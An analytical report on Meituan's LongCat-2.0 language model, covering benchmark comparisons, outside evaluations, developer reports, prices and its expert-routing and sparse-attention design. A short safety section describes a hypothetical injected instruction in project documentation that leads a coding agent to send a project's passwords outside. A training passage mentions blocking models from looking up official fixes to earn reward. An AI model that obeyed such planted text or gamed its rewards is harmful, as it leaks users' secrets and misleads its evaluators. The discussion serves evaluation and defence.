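| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 59.5 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 73.8 | – | 71.7 | 78.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.3 | – | 77.8 | 80.5 | 84.8 |

LongCat-2.0 leads GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro by 0.9 points, or about seven of 731 tasks. That lead is roughly a third of a standard error, far too small to support the press reports that LongCat-2.0 beats GPT-5.5 at coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 leads by 3.0 points in Meituan's table, and by more if the official leaderboard's scores for GPT-5.5 are right. GPT-5.5 also leads on six of the seven tests outside coding, all but IMO-AnswerBench.

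Claude Opus 4.6, which was already out when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, is about level with LongCat-2.0. It trails by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro and leads by 0.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 4.7 leads LongCat-2.0 on all three tests, but either of the leaderboard's scores for Opus 4.7 would put it behind on Terminal-Bench, where it leads by 0.9 points in Meituan's table.

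Claude Opus 4.8 clearly leads LongCat-2.0, by 9.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, 8.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 7.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench Pro lead is about 71 tasks, or 3.9 standard errors. With the three tests weighted equally, Opus 4.8's combined lead is 4.3 standard errors, compared with 1.26 for LongCat-2.0's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different harnesses could explain part of the gap, but they would have to favour Opus 4.8 heavily on all three tests to explain all of it.

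Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, according to 财新网's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026), so it was the most recent Claude model in the table and at most two months old when Meituan announced LongCat-2.0. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were also out by the end of May, as both appear in the ranking of that date. Meituan therefore included its strongest recent competitors in the table. LongCat-2.0 lost to them, but the press focused on the column in which it won.

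Nugraha writes that LongCat-2.0 trails Opus 4.8 on every row, but it leads on three tests outside coding: RWSearch by 1.5 points, IFEval by 4.0 and IMO-AnswerBench by 6.5.

### Models missing from the table

Meituan left out a newer Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was released in May, but this did not obviously make LongCat-2.0 look better. In Artificial Analysis's index, as copied by lmlearning.cn, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, the highest of any Google model. The index combines ten tests, including science, long documents and general agent work, so Gemini 3.5 Flash could still be better at coding. But a company looking for Google's strongest general model in June had good reason to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro.

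The absence of open-weight models matters more. Nugraha points out that Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with none of the models that a team looking for open weights would consider. Meituan is open about this in the card, which describes a comparison with "leading proprietary models". But the lead over Gemini does not help a buyer who has already decided on open weights choose between models, because Google has not released Gemini's weights.

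The most awkward omission from Meituan's table is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Tabbit reports that GLM-5.2 scored 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, 2.6 points above LongCat-2.0, and that its weights had been available under the MIT licence for two weeks when Meituan published the table. LongCat-2.0 therefore did not have the best published SWE-bench Pro score among open-weight models on the day it launched, though a lead of about 19 tasks, or one standard error, doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 is the better model.

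Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 76.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Moonshot's own tests. LongCat-2.0's score of 77.3 is higher by two tasks, a gap as small as the one between LongCat-2.0 and Gemini. In the May ranking, Kimi K2.6 had 54 points, three fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the closest match to LongCat-2.0 in design. According to Nugraha, it has the same 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, accepts a million tokens of input and has the same licence. It scored 52 in the May ranking at its highest reasoning setting. Because the two models are the same size and equally accessible, a table comparing them would have revealed much more about Meituan's training methods than one comparing LongCat-2.0 with Gemini.

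### Safety reporting

The model card contains no safety results. In it, Meituan says that it has not comprehensively evaluated the model for every possible application. It tells developers to assess accuracy, safety and fairness themselves before using the model in "sensitive or high-risk scenarios", and makes them and their users responsible for complying with the law on privacy, data protection and content.

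None of the ten tests measures how often LongCat-2.0 would follow a malicious instruction planted in a project's files, or whether it would delete files it had no reason to touch. A coding agent runs commands on a real computer, often with access to passwords and private code. Suppose someone adds a sentence to a project's documentation that tells any AI agent reading it to send the project's passwords to an outside address. An agent that obeyed could still fix the bug it was working on, pass every hidden test and get full credit on SWE-bench Pro.

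Open weights make the deployer's own assessment more important. A company that offers a model only as a service can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Someone who downloads LongCat-2.0 runs it without that check unless they build one. The MIT licence also lets them retrain the model, which can weaken the effect of any safety training Meituan gave it.

Meituan trained its next model, LongCat-2.5, on situations that included "safety defence", reasoning and following detailed instructions, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). The article gives no scores for safety defence.

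### LongCat-2.5 and Gemini's successors

Meituan offered developers a preview of LongCat-2.0's successor, LongCat-2.5, less than three months after LongCat-2.0 came out. TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026) dates the preview to 25 September. The full release followed on 2 November, and 东方财富网's *LongCat-2.5开源* (2026) reports that Meituan published the weights under the MIT licence on the evening of 9 November.

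Meituan says that the new model's results on several major benchmarks fall between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. 秦 adds that LongCat-2.5 beats Opus 5 on some tests. These are the scores that the Chinese press reported:

| Test | Type of task | LongCat-2.5 | Position among the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Automating work | 51.8 | First, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (50.3) |
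| BrowseComp | Web research | 91.9 | First |
| 3DCodeBench | Turning text into 3D models | 55.4 | First, by a small margin |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 38.5 | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, behind Claude Opus 5 |

The first three scores come from 快科技's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026) and the last from 智东西. Meituan tested nine benchmarks. LongCat-2.5 also came first on LongCatClawBench, which, judging by its name, is another of Meituan's own benchmarks. 快科技 reports that the model remains somewhat behind the best foreign models on code and command-line tasks. Its clearest successes are therefore in web research and automation rather than in programming, the subject of the July headlines.

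LongCat-2.5 scored 38.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and LongCat-2.0 scored 70.8 on version 2.1. The two versions are different tests, and a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other, so the lower score doesn't mean that LongCat-2.5 is worse at the command line.

BrowseComp is the only test in this group that was also in the June table, so it allows a rough comparison of the two generations. LongCat-2.0 was 6.0 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's cited score and trailed four of its five rivals. About four months later, LongCat-2.5 is 6.0 points ahead of Gemini, a gain of 12 points relative to that model. Better search tools may have contributed to that gain, along with the better model.

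Meituan also seems to have taken leaked solutions seriously. According to 智东西, it cut off the model's internet access during training and erased the projects' saved history and cached files, so that the model could not earn a reward by looking up the official fix. A second language model reviewed the whole record of each attempt, and Meituan corrected hidden tests that rejected good solutions or accepted bad ones. The article describes these precautions only for the training of LongCat-2.5, not for its benchmark runs.

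Google had also followed Gemini 3.5 Flash in May with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, then Gemini 3.8 Flash and, by December, Gemini 4. Of the rivals in Meituan's November comparison, 快科技 names Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, but no Google model.

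## Outside tests and developers' experience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of language models, gave LongCat-2.0 33.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46 on the June 2026 version of its general index. The firm's coding results also favour Gemini, contrary to Meituan's table. Developers who have used LongCat-2.0 disagree about how good it is. Its clearest advantage over Gemini is its lower price.

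### What Artificial Analysis tests

The firm revises its general index, the Intelligence Index, every few months. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June, two weeks before Meituan announced LongCat-2.0:

| Test | Type of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service with tools | 14% |
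| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, and admitting ignorance | 12% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% |

Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode test programming, and together they make up 24% of the index. In SciCode, a model is given a laboratory problem broken into steps, along with the scientific background, and writes the Python code for the next step. The firm had a separate Coding Index that combined SciCode with Terminal-Bench Hard, according to *Artificial Analysis Coding Index*, a third-party description from February. Terminal-Bench Hard is an older set of command-line tasks that Terminal-Bench 2.1 has since replaced.

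Artificial Analysis tests models under far more equal conditions than those behind Meituan's coding table. It gives every model the same prompts, without worked examples. Reasoning models can write as many tokens as their developers allow, while other models are limited to 16,384. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, every model uses the Terminus-2 harness and gets three attempts at each task, with at least two hours per attempt. A slow server therefore lowers a model's score much less than it would under the benchmark's normal time limits.

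### The two models' scores

Artificial Analysis's scores for LongCat-2.0 are available on sites that republish its data. LLMBase's *2.0* has a copy from July. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a profile on the site AI Benchmark Model, has the corresponding scores for Gemini. They agree with the two that Artificial Analysis itself reported in April, on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard.

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference |
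|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 35.4 | 58.9 | −23.5 |
| GPQA-diamond | 78.0 | 94.1 | −16.1 |
| AA-LCR | 58.0 | 72.7 | −14.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1 | 44.7 | −12.6 |
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | 33.5 | 46 | −12.5 |

Gemini's scores on the four separate tests date from version 4.0 of the index, but Artificial Analysis's version history lists no changes to those tests in version 4.1. The largest gap, 23.5 points, is on SciCode, the only programming test of the four. Gemini does particularly well on SciCode, and in February the firm found that it had the highest score of any model. SciCode also tests scientific knowledge, so this result doesn't imply an equally large gap in repairing a website.

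LLMBase also lists a Coding Index of 45.3 for LongCat-2.0, which allows an estimate of its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Gemini's scores show how the firm weighted the two parts of the index. Gemini had 53.8 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 58.9 on SciCode, and counting the first twice gives

(2 × 53.8 + 58.9)/3 = 55.5,

which is exactly its published Coding Index. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index keeps the same two-to-one ratio, with weights of 16% and 8%. If the Coding Index did too, LongCat-2.0's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was

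(3 × 45.3 − 35.4)/2 ≈ 50.

Meituan reported 70.8 on the same 89 tasks, which gave LongCat-2.0 a 0.1-point lead over Gemini. With a score of 50, it would instead trail even Gemini's lowest published score (65.6) by more than 15 points. The estimate is much less certain than the SciCode result because it relies on copied scores and an assumed weighting. But the 20-point shortfall is too large to be chance, and slow servers are an unlikely cause because each attempt has two hours.

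Gemini's position varies across outside rankings. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, it placed only seventh for coding in February on Arena, where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each.

### Why the general score fell to 19.7

Opper's *LongCat 2.0* page, which also draws on Artificial Analysis, shows that LongCat-2.0's score on the Intelligence Index had dropped from 33.5 to 19.7 by September. Its scores on the separate tests had stayed level or risen, to 34 on Humanity's Last Exam, 65 on long documents and 36 on SciCode, so the drop did not mean the model had become worse.

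The index itself changed twice in September. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis released on 4 September, removed GPQA-diamond because the best models' scores had become too high to tell the models apart. LongCat-2.0 had scored 78.0 on that test, which had a 6% weight and so contributed 4.7 of its 33.5 index points. Version 4.2 also added two harder tests, one of long office projects and one of long PDF documents, which together made up a quarter of the index. Later that month, version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0.

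Changes listed in the version history also explain some of the small rises. The firm updated the long-document test and gave SciCode programs five minutes to finish instead of one, so that slow but correct code no longer failed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell as well:

| Index version | In use | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | – | 57 |
| 4.1 | June to August | 33.5 | 46 |
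| 4.2 or 4.3 | September to October | 19.7 | 30 |
| 5.0 | From October | – | – |

Gemini's 30 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, whose list of tests best fits version 4.3. LongCat-2.0's 19.7 could be from version 4.2 or 4.3, so the gap of about 10 points in that row is approximate. Comparing LongCat-2.0's September score with Gemini's June score gives a misleading gap of 26 points, more than twice as large. On 30 October, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had no score for either model on the new version.

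Opper still listed the Coding Index at 45.3 in September, although the SciCode score used to calculate it had changed, so the figure was probably left over from July. In November, Artificial Analysis listed an index for coding agents but no longer listed the Coding Index.

### GPQA-diamond: 78.0 against 88.9

Meituan's figure and the outside figure are easiest to compare on GPQA-diamond, because its 198 questions are fixed and need no harness. Meituan's 88.9% is 176 correct answers, and Artificial Analysis's 78.0% is about 154. The difference of 22 questions is about three standard errors, even if the two results are treated as coming from different sets of questions.

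Artificial Analysis measured 94.1 for Gemini, close to the 94.3 that Meituan cites. Artificial Analysis's way of running the test is therefore not especially harsh, and the gap between the two sources' scores for LongCat-2.0 must come from something specific to that model.

Models usually do worse on science questions when they answer without thinking first, but that may not explain LongCat-2.0's result, because Artificial Analysis seems to have run it with thinking on. The firm's leaderboard labels other models "non-reasoning" but not LongCat-2.0. It also lists a total time of 36 seconds for a 500-token answer. The first token takes 2.7 seconds, and 500 tokens at 75 a second take another 6.7, which leaves about 27 seconds for thinking. These are speed figures, so they don't prove that the firm used the same setting for the science questions.

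The prompt is a less likely explanation. Artificial Analysis asks the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A", and a program then looks for the letter. If it doesn't find that exact form, it tries eight others, including "answer is B" and a lone letter at the end. For the prompt to be the cause, LongCat-2.0 would have had to answer about 22 questions correctly in forms that none of the nine patterns matched.

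Hosting could matter more, because the company that serves a model may run a compressed copy of the weights or cut off long answers before the model reaches a conclusion. Compression alone rarely lowers a model's score by 11 points, but an answer cut off mid-reasoning usually scores nothing. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and withholds results if failures persist. This protects against outages, but not against a service that shortens answers without returning an error.

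The remaining possibility is that Meituan tested under unusually favourable conditions. Its model card doesn't give the prompt, the thinking setting or the number of attempts for GPQA-diamond. If the estimate of 50 on Terminal-Bench is right, LongCat-2.0 fell short of Meituan's figures on two very different tests. A badly worded science prompt could explain only the GPQA-diamond shortfall, but both could be due to a poorly served model or favourable settings at Meituan. In either case, a developer who pays for a hosted LongCat-2.0 should expect results closer to the outside scores than to Meituan's, if the service is like the one Artificial Analysis used.

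### Two months as Owl Alpha

Many developers used LongCat-2.0 under the name Owl Alpha before Meituan announced it. According to Nugraha, the free model appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter in late April and disappeared on 30 June, the day of the announcement.

Users had tried to identify Owl Alpha from the start. One concluded that the model was Chinese, reporting that it had described Taiwan as part of China. Another ran Owl Alpha and Meituan's preview of LongCat-2.0 side by side and found the same replies, ten-second response time and million-token limit. Nugraha later noticed that an example in Meituan's developer documentation shows the model calling itself "OWL".

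Owl Alpha was almost certainly the anonymous preview that 魏 reports, since the dates and the marketplace match and the users' evidence supports the link. However, 魏 doesn't use the name, and Nugraha writes that Meituan has never acknowledged Owl Alpha.

魏 reports that by the end of June the model was among the top three on OpenRouter by total calls. By monthly calls, it ranked first in the Hermes harness, second in Claude Code (behind Claude Opus 4.8) and third in OpenClaw.

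Owl Alpha was free and Claude Opus 4.8 was not, so developers had good reason to choose Owl Alpha for large, unimportant jobs. These rankings therefore do not show that developers thought it was the second-best model for Claude Code. One Reddit user ran 3.6 billion tokens through it. At a typical mix of input and output, that many tokens would have cost about $6,300 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the user might well have run a smaller job if they had had to pay.

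A count of calls also includes failures. If one agent fixes a bug in 20 calls and another makes 60 and still fails, the second counts three times as much. OpenRouter also counts only its own traffic, so a Claude Code user who pays Anthropic directly doesn't appear in the ranking. The figures do show that LongCat-2.0 worked well enough in these harnesses that people kept using it for weeks. A better measure of quality would be how many of them stayed once Meituan began charging.

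### What developers reported

The heaviest user Nugraha quotes, at 3.6 billion tokens, ran the model in Hermes and was pleased with it. This user found it weaker than the leading models on riddles and one-shot tests but good at following instructions, making a plan and keeping to it, even when the text had become very long. The user built several apps with it from start to finish. A developer on Hacker News who bought tokens after the launch also thought it was below the best models, but called it "a dependable workhorse" that could navigate a large project.

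Other developers had bad experiences with Owl Alpha. One who had used it a lot complained that it ignored prompts, and rated it well below GPT-5.5 and even below Google's much older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another, who used it only for code, found it buggy and advised people to avoid it.

The two sides disagree on whether the model follows instructions, though both could observe this directly. They may have used different harnesses or given it very different work. Nugraha's impression is that people who ran it as an agent tended to like it, while those who judged its intelligence tended not to, though he notes exceptions.

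These accounts come from people who chose to post, and none of the accounts Nugraha quotes compares LongCat-2.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same job. They are more useful for finding practical faults than for ranking models. Many of these users formed their opinion before they knew who had made the model, which is an advantage over reactions to a product launch.

### Tool calls and context length

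On launch day, a Hacker News user could not get LongCat-2.0 to use any tools. A model calls a tool by writing text in a fixed format that the harness recognises. LongCat-2.0 put its tool calls inside its own marker, which the user's harnesses did not support.

In the bill-splitting example, the model would correctly issue a call to search the project for the word "split", but the harness would treat the call as ordinary text and run nothing. The repair would fail at the first step, however good the model was at programming. LongCat-2.0 also takes the details inside a call as a structured object, whereas the usual standard, developed by OpenAI, uses a single string of text, so older software needs a small adapter.

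According to Nugraha, Meituan's documentation lists the settings for tools but doesn't explain them or give an example. It does have instructions for connecting twelve programs, including Claude Code and Codex. A developer who uses one of these programs is less likely to run into the problem than one who writes a new harness.

Meituan advertises a context length of one million tokens for LongCat-2.0, meaning the model can take in that much text at once. A sparse attention method makes this length practical. But the configuration file that comes with the weights sets the limit at 262,144 tokens, so someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged gets about a quarter of the advertised length. The file also includes settings for YaRN, a technique for extending a model's context length, that would allow up to 983,040 tokens.

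The hosted service appears to offer the full context length. LLMBase listed a context of 1,048,756 tokens in July, and Artificial Analysis also lists a million. Meituan's own service limits each answer to 128,000 tokens, and the tokens reserved for the answer count towards the context length.

Raising the context limit on a private copy takes a lot of memory. The smallest set-up that the developers of the SGLang software have verified uses eight Nvidia B300 chips. Nugraha calculates that this set-up has about 69 gigabytes left after loading the weights, and that each token of context takes 43,776 bytes. That is enough for six requests of 262,144 tokens at once, but only one request of a million tokens.

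### Prices and cost per task

Per token, LongCat-2.0 is much cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meituan has a list price and a launch discount with no announced end date. Gemini's prices are from Artificial Analysis, and all are in dollars per million tokens:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LongCat-2.0, list | LongCat-2.0, discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Output | 12.00 | 2.95 | 1.20 |
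| Typical mix | 1.74 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The last row uses Artificial Analysis's standard mix of 70% repeated input, 20% new input and 10% output. Repeated input matters because a coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and both companies charge much less for text their servers have already processed. Gemini's prices double for requests above 200,000 tokens, while LongCat-2.0's stay the same up to a million.

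A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses enough extra tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost an average of $1.44 per task on the autumn version of the Intelligence Index. With the same token usage, LongCat-2.0 would cost about 38 cents at the list price and 15 cents with the discount. It would cost as much as Gemini if it used 3.8 times as many tokens, or 9.4 times as many with the discount.

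Gemini used 67 million tokens on the whole index, below the median of 81 million for models in its price range. LongCat-2.0 thinks by default, and Meituan bills the thinking as output, so the model probably uses more tokens than its short final answers suggest. Even so, a ratio of 3.8 would be a large difference between two reasoning models.

The Terminal-Bench team's 445 attempts with Gemini and Terminus-2 cost about $230, or 52 cents each. Because 65.6% of them succeeded, each success cost 79 cents, including the cost of failed attempts. If LongCat-2.0 used the same number of tokens and solved only 50% of the tasks, as the estimate from the Coding Index implies, each success would cost 27 cents at the list price. At that success rate, it would stay cheaper than Gemini until it needed about 2.9 times as many tokens. These figures leave out the time a developer spends checking and redoing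 failed work, which can easily cost more than 50 cents.

Gemini is also faster. In late October, Artificial Analysis measured 134 tokens a second for Gemini and 75 for LongCat-2.0. A 500-token answer took 24 seconds with Gemini and 36 with LongCat-2.0, including thinking time.

Most developers outside China have to use LongCat-2.0 through OpenRouter, because the only payment methods Nugraha found in Meituan's documentation are the Chinese services WeChat and Alipay. He also found no explanation in Meituan's FAQ of how long the company keeps users' text or whether it trains on it. One developer had avoided Owl Alpha because of its privacy policy.

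For a buyer who mainly wants a low price, DeepSeek V4 Pro is a stronger competitor to LongCat-2.0 than Gemini is. It scored 44 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 10.5 points above LongCat-2.0. At the list prices Nugraha gives, the typical mix on DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about 18 cents per million tokens, the same as LongCat-2.0's discounted price and well under half its list price.

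## How LongCat-2.0 was designed and trained for coding

Most of LongCat-2.0's unusual features make it cheaper to run or let it process longer texts. No published experiment isolates the effect of any of them on its coding scores. Meituan's tests of some of these features on smaller models suggest that training mattered more than architecture.

As of early December 2026, Meituan does not appear to have published a full technical report on LongCat-2.0. Its most detailed publication on the design, *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 3 August 2026), covers only how the model handles long texts. The best source on the mixture of experts is still the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* on the 2025 model.

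### One token's path through the experts

A language model is a stack of layers that represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer revises. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token on its own. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token.

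LongCat-Flash has 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, according to LMSYS. A zero-computation expert returns its input unchanged, so it uses almost no computation. LongCat-2.0 also has these experts, which pipenetwork calls "identity experts" in *LongCat 2.0 2bit*, its compressed copy of the released weights.

If *x* is the list of numbers for one token, the experts' combined output is

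MoE(*x*) = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*),

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. For a zero-computation expert, *E*ᵢ(*x*) = *x*. The router gives each expert a share *R*ᵢ(*x*), and the shares add up to 1. It then adds a bias *b*ᵢ to each share and selects the *K* experts with the highest totals. The weight *g*ᵢ is *R*ᵢ(*x*) for the selected experts and zero for the rest.

Suppose a layer has four ordinary experts (1 to 4) and two zero-computation experts (5 and 6), and the router selects three:

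| Expert | Share | Bias | Total | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 | No |
| 4 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 5 (zero-computation) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 6 (zero-computation) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | No |

The output is 0.30 *E*₁(*x*) + 0.10 *E*₄(*x*) + 0.25 *x*. Expert 3 had a larger share than expert 4, but its bias kept it from being selected. The biases affect only which experts the router selects, not how much weight the selected ones get.

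This token needed two networks instead of three, but another might need all three or none. According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*, LongCat-2.0 sends easy tokens such as punctuation and spaces to zero-computation experts. In a line of code, a closing bracket would then take less computation than a function name.

### The controller

Left alone, the router tends to use the zero-computation experts too little, which wastes computation on easy tokens. Meituan corrects this during training by adjusting the bias of each ordinary expert after every step:

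Δ*b*ᵢ = μ ( *K*ₑ/(*KN*) − *T*ᵢ/(*KT*) ).

Here *N* is the number of ordinary experts, *K*ₑ the target average number of them used per token, *T* the number of tokens in the step, *T*ᵢ the number routed to expert *i*, and μ the adjustment speed. The first fraction is the expert's target share of all selections, and the second is its actual share. The biases of the zero-computation experts stay fixed because these experts automatically get the remaining selections.

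For example, suppose *N* = 512, *K* = 12, *K*ₑ = 8, and a step contains 64,000 tokens. The router then makes 768,000 selections, and each ordinary expert should get 1/768 of them, or 1,000. If one expert gets 1,500, its bias changes by μ(1,000 − 1,500)/768,000, or about −0.00065μ, so the router becomes slightly less likely to select it in the next step.

The LongCat-Flash report calls this a PID controller, a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity, such as an oven's temperature, at a target. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average had settled at 8 ordinary experts per token, and it stayed within 1% of that number. The number of experts used for individual tokens still varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.

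LongCat-2.0 uses 33 to 56 billion parameters per token, and about 48 billion on average. A token probably uses 33 billion when all its selected experts are zero-computation ones. That figure is close to the 31.4 billion parameters that kernelpool's *LongCat 2.0 3bit UVMAX*, another compressed copy, lists for attention and the other layers that every token passes through. The average is about two-thirds of the way up the range, as it was in LongCat-Flash, so Meituan probably kept the same balance of about two ordinary experts for every zero-computation one. By kernelpool's count, the ordinary experts hold 1.47 trillion parameters, and an average token uses about 1% of them.

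Meituan tested the zero-computation experts on a small model. One version always used 8 ordinary experts, or 6 billion parameters, per token. The other selected 12 experts per token, on average 8 ordinary and 4 zero-computation, and used 4.2 to 7.0 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation, the second version was consistently better at predicting text it had not seen in training.

Both LongCat models also have a shortcut in each layer. The experts are spread over many chips, and the shortcut lets the chips compute another part of the layer while tokens are being sent to the experts. Meituan trained several models of up to 193 billion parameters with and without the shortcut, and their learning curves were almost identical, so the shortcut makes the model faster without noticeably changing its quality.

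### DeepSeek's indexer

The text a coding agent reads grows quickly as the harness appends files and test results. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of *L* tokens requires about *L*²/2 comparisons in every layer, so doubling the length quadruples the work. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons per layer.

LongCat-2.0's attention builds on a method from DeepSeek, which first uses a cheap component, the indexer, to find the earlier tokens that matter. For the current token *t* and an earlier token *s*, the indexer computes the score

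*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*t*) · ReLU(*q*ⱼ(*t*) · *k*(*s*)).

The key *k*(*s*) is a short list of numbers that describes the earlier token. Each query *q*ⱼ(*t*) is a list of the same length describing information that might be relevant to the current token. The product *q*ⱼ(*t*) · *k*(*s*) is large when the two lists match. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the weights *w*ⱼ(*t*) set how much each query counts.

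The model then selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and applies full attention only to those. Suppose an agent is about to write a call to `split_bill`, and the function's definition is 600,000 tokens back. If the indexer scores the definition highly enough, the model can get the order of the arguments from it. Otherwise, attention in that layer cannot reach the definition.

The indexer learns by imitating full attention. At first, the developers freeze the rest of the model and train only the indexer to reduce

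*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) log( *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) ),

where *p*(*s*) is the share of attention that token *s* receives under full attention, and *q*(*s*) is the share that the indexer's scores would give it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The developers then train the indexer and the model together, with attention restricted to the selected tokens.

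DeepSeek's method makes the attention step linear, since each token needs at most 2,048 comparisons, or about 2 billion for a text of a million tokens. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token to find the best ones. That takes 500 billion scores per layer, about 244 times the number of comparisons in the attention step.

Each score takes much less computation than a full attention comparison, so the indexer matters little in short texts. Zan and colleagues found that when the model is generating text, the indexer takes up 26% of one layer's running time with 4,000 tokens of context and 90% with a million.

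### Meituan's three changes

With **streaming-aware indexing**, the model always selects the first 16 tokens of the text and the latest 1,024, and the indexer chooses the other 1,008. In a smaller LongCat model with full attention, the opening and most recent tokens received about 83% of all attention. The main benefit is faster memory access, because neighbouring tokens are stored together and a chip can read them in one go. Reading scattered tokens had used only about 4.5% of the available memory bandwidth on Meituan's chips.

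A larger fixed share would be faster still, but it can make the model worse at finding information in long texts. Zan and colleagues tested this by hiding a line in a long text and asking the model to retrieve it. With 50% of the selection fixed, the model did as well as with full attention, but with 75% it did clearly worse on texts of 128,000 tokens.

**Cross-layer indexing** runs the indexer in only one of every two layers, and the next layer reuses the selected tokens. Neighbouring layers share only 57% of their top tokens, but one layer's selection still covers about 93% of the next layer's attention. The developers train the shared indexer to imitate both layers by adding their two KL terms. At 128,000 tokens, the model found the hidden line 96% of the time with this training and 70% without it. When four layers shared an indexer, the rate was 82% even with the training.

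**Hierarchical indexing** avoids scoring every token. It divides the text into pages of 128 tokens and each page into 16 blocks of eight tokens. It averages the keys in each block, scores the averages, and keeps the 1,024 pages with the highest totals. The ordinary indexer then scores only the tokens on those pages, so if the page that defines `split_bill` was dropped, the indexer can't find the definition. Unlike the other two changes, this one needs no training, and developers can switch it on or off in a finished model.

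### Comparisons at one million tokens

The saving is easiest to see for a single new token at the end of a million-token text. These are the scores the indexer computes, averaged over the layers, if LongCat-2.0 uses the settings that Zan and colleagues give for smaller models:

| Method | Scores per layer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's indexer | 1,000,000 |
| With streaming-aware indexing | 998,960 |
| With cross-layer indexing as well | 499,480 |
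| With hierarchical indexing as well | about 128,000 |

Streaming-aware indexing removes only the 1,040 fixed tokens from the count, since its purpose is faster memory access. Cross-layer indexing halves the remaining count. Hierarchical indexing computes 125,000 scores for the block averages and 131,072 for the tokens on the selected pages, for a total of 256,072 scores shared by two layers.

The real saving may be smaller. In a 69-billion-parameter model, Meituan did not use hierarchical indexing for the first four of 14 indexers, because mistakes there did the most harm. With that setup, the average would be about 234,000 scores per layer.

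SiliconFlow, a company that hosts LongCat-2.0, advertises that the cost of processing long texts "drops from quadratic to linear". This is wrong, even with all three changes switched on. Over a whole text of *L* tokens, one hierarchical indexer computes roughly

*L*²/16 + 131,072*L*

scores. The first term comes from the block averages, whose number keeps growing with the text. Going from one million to two million tokens multiplies the total by about 2.6, compared with 2 for a linear cost and 4 for a quadratic one. Beyond about 2.1 million tokens, the quadratic term is the larger of the two. i-SCOOP's phrase "closer to linear" is fair for texts of up to a million tokens.

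Zan and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. For a batch of 2,048 new tokens, the time to score whole pages doubled with each doubling of the preceding text, from 4.9 milliseconds at 256,000 tokens to 19.2 at a million. A linear method would take the same time per batch at any length. The second step stayed at 27.8 milliseconds. Together, the two steps took 47 milliseconds at a million tokens, compared with 193 for the plain indexer.

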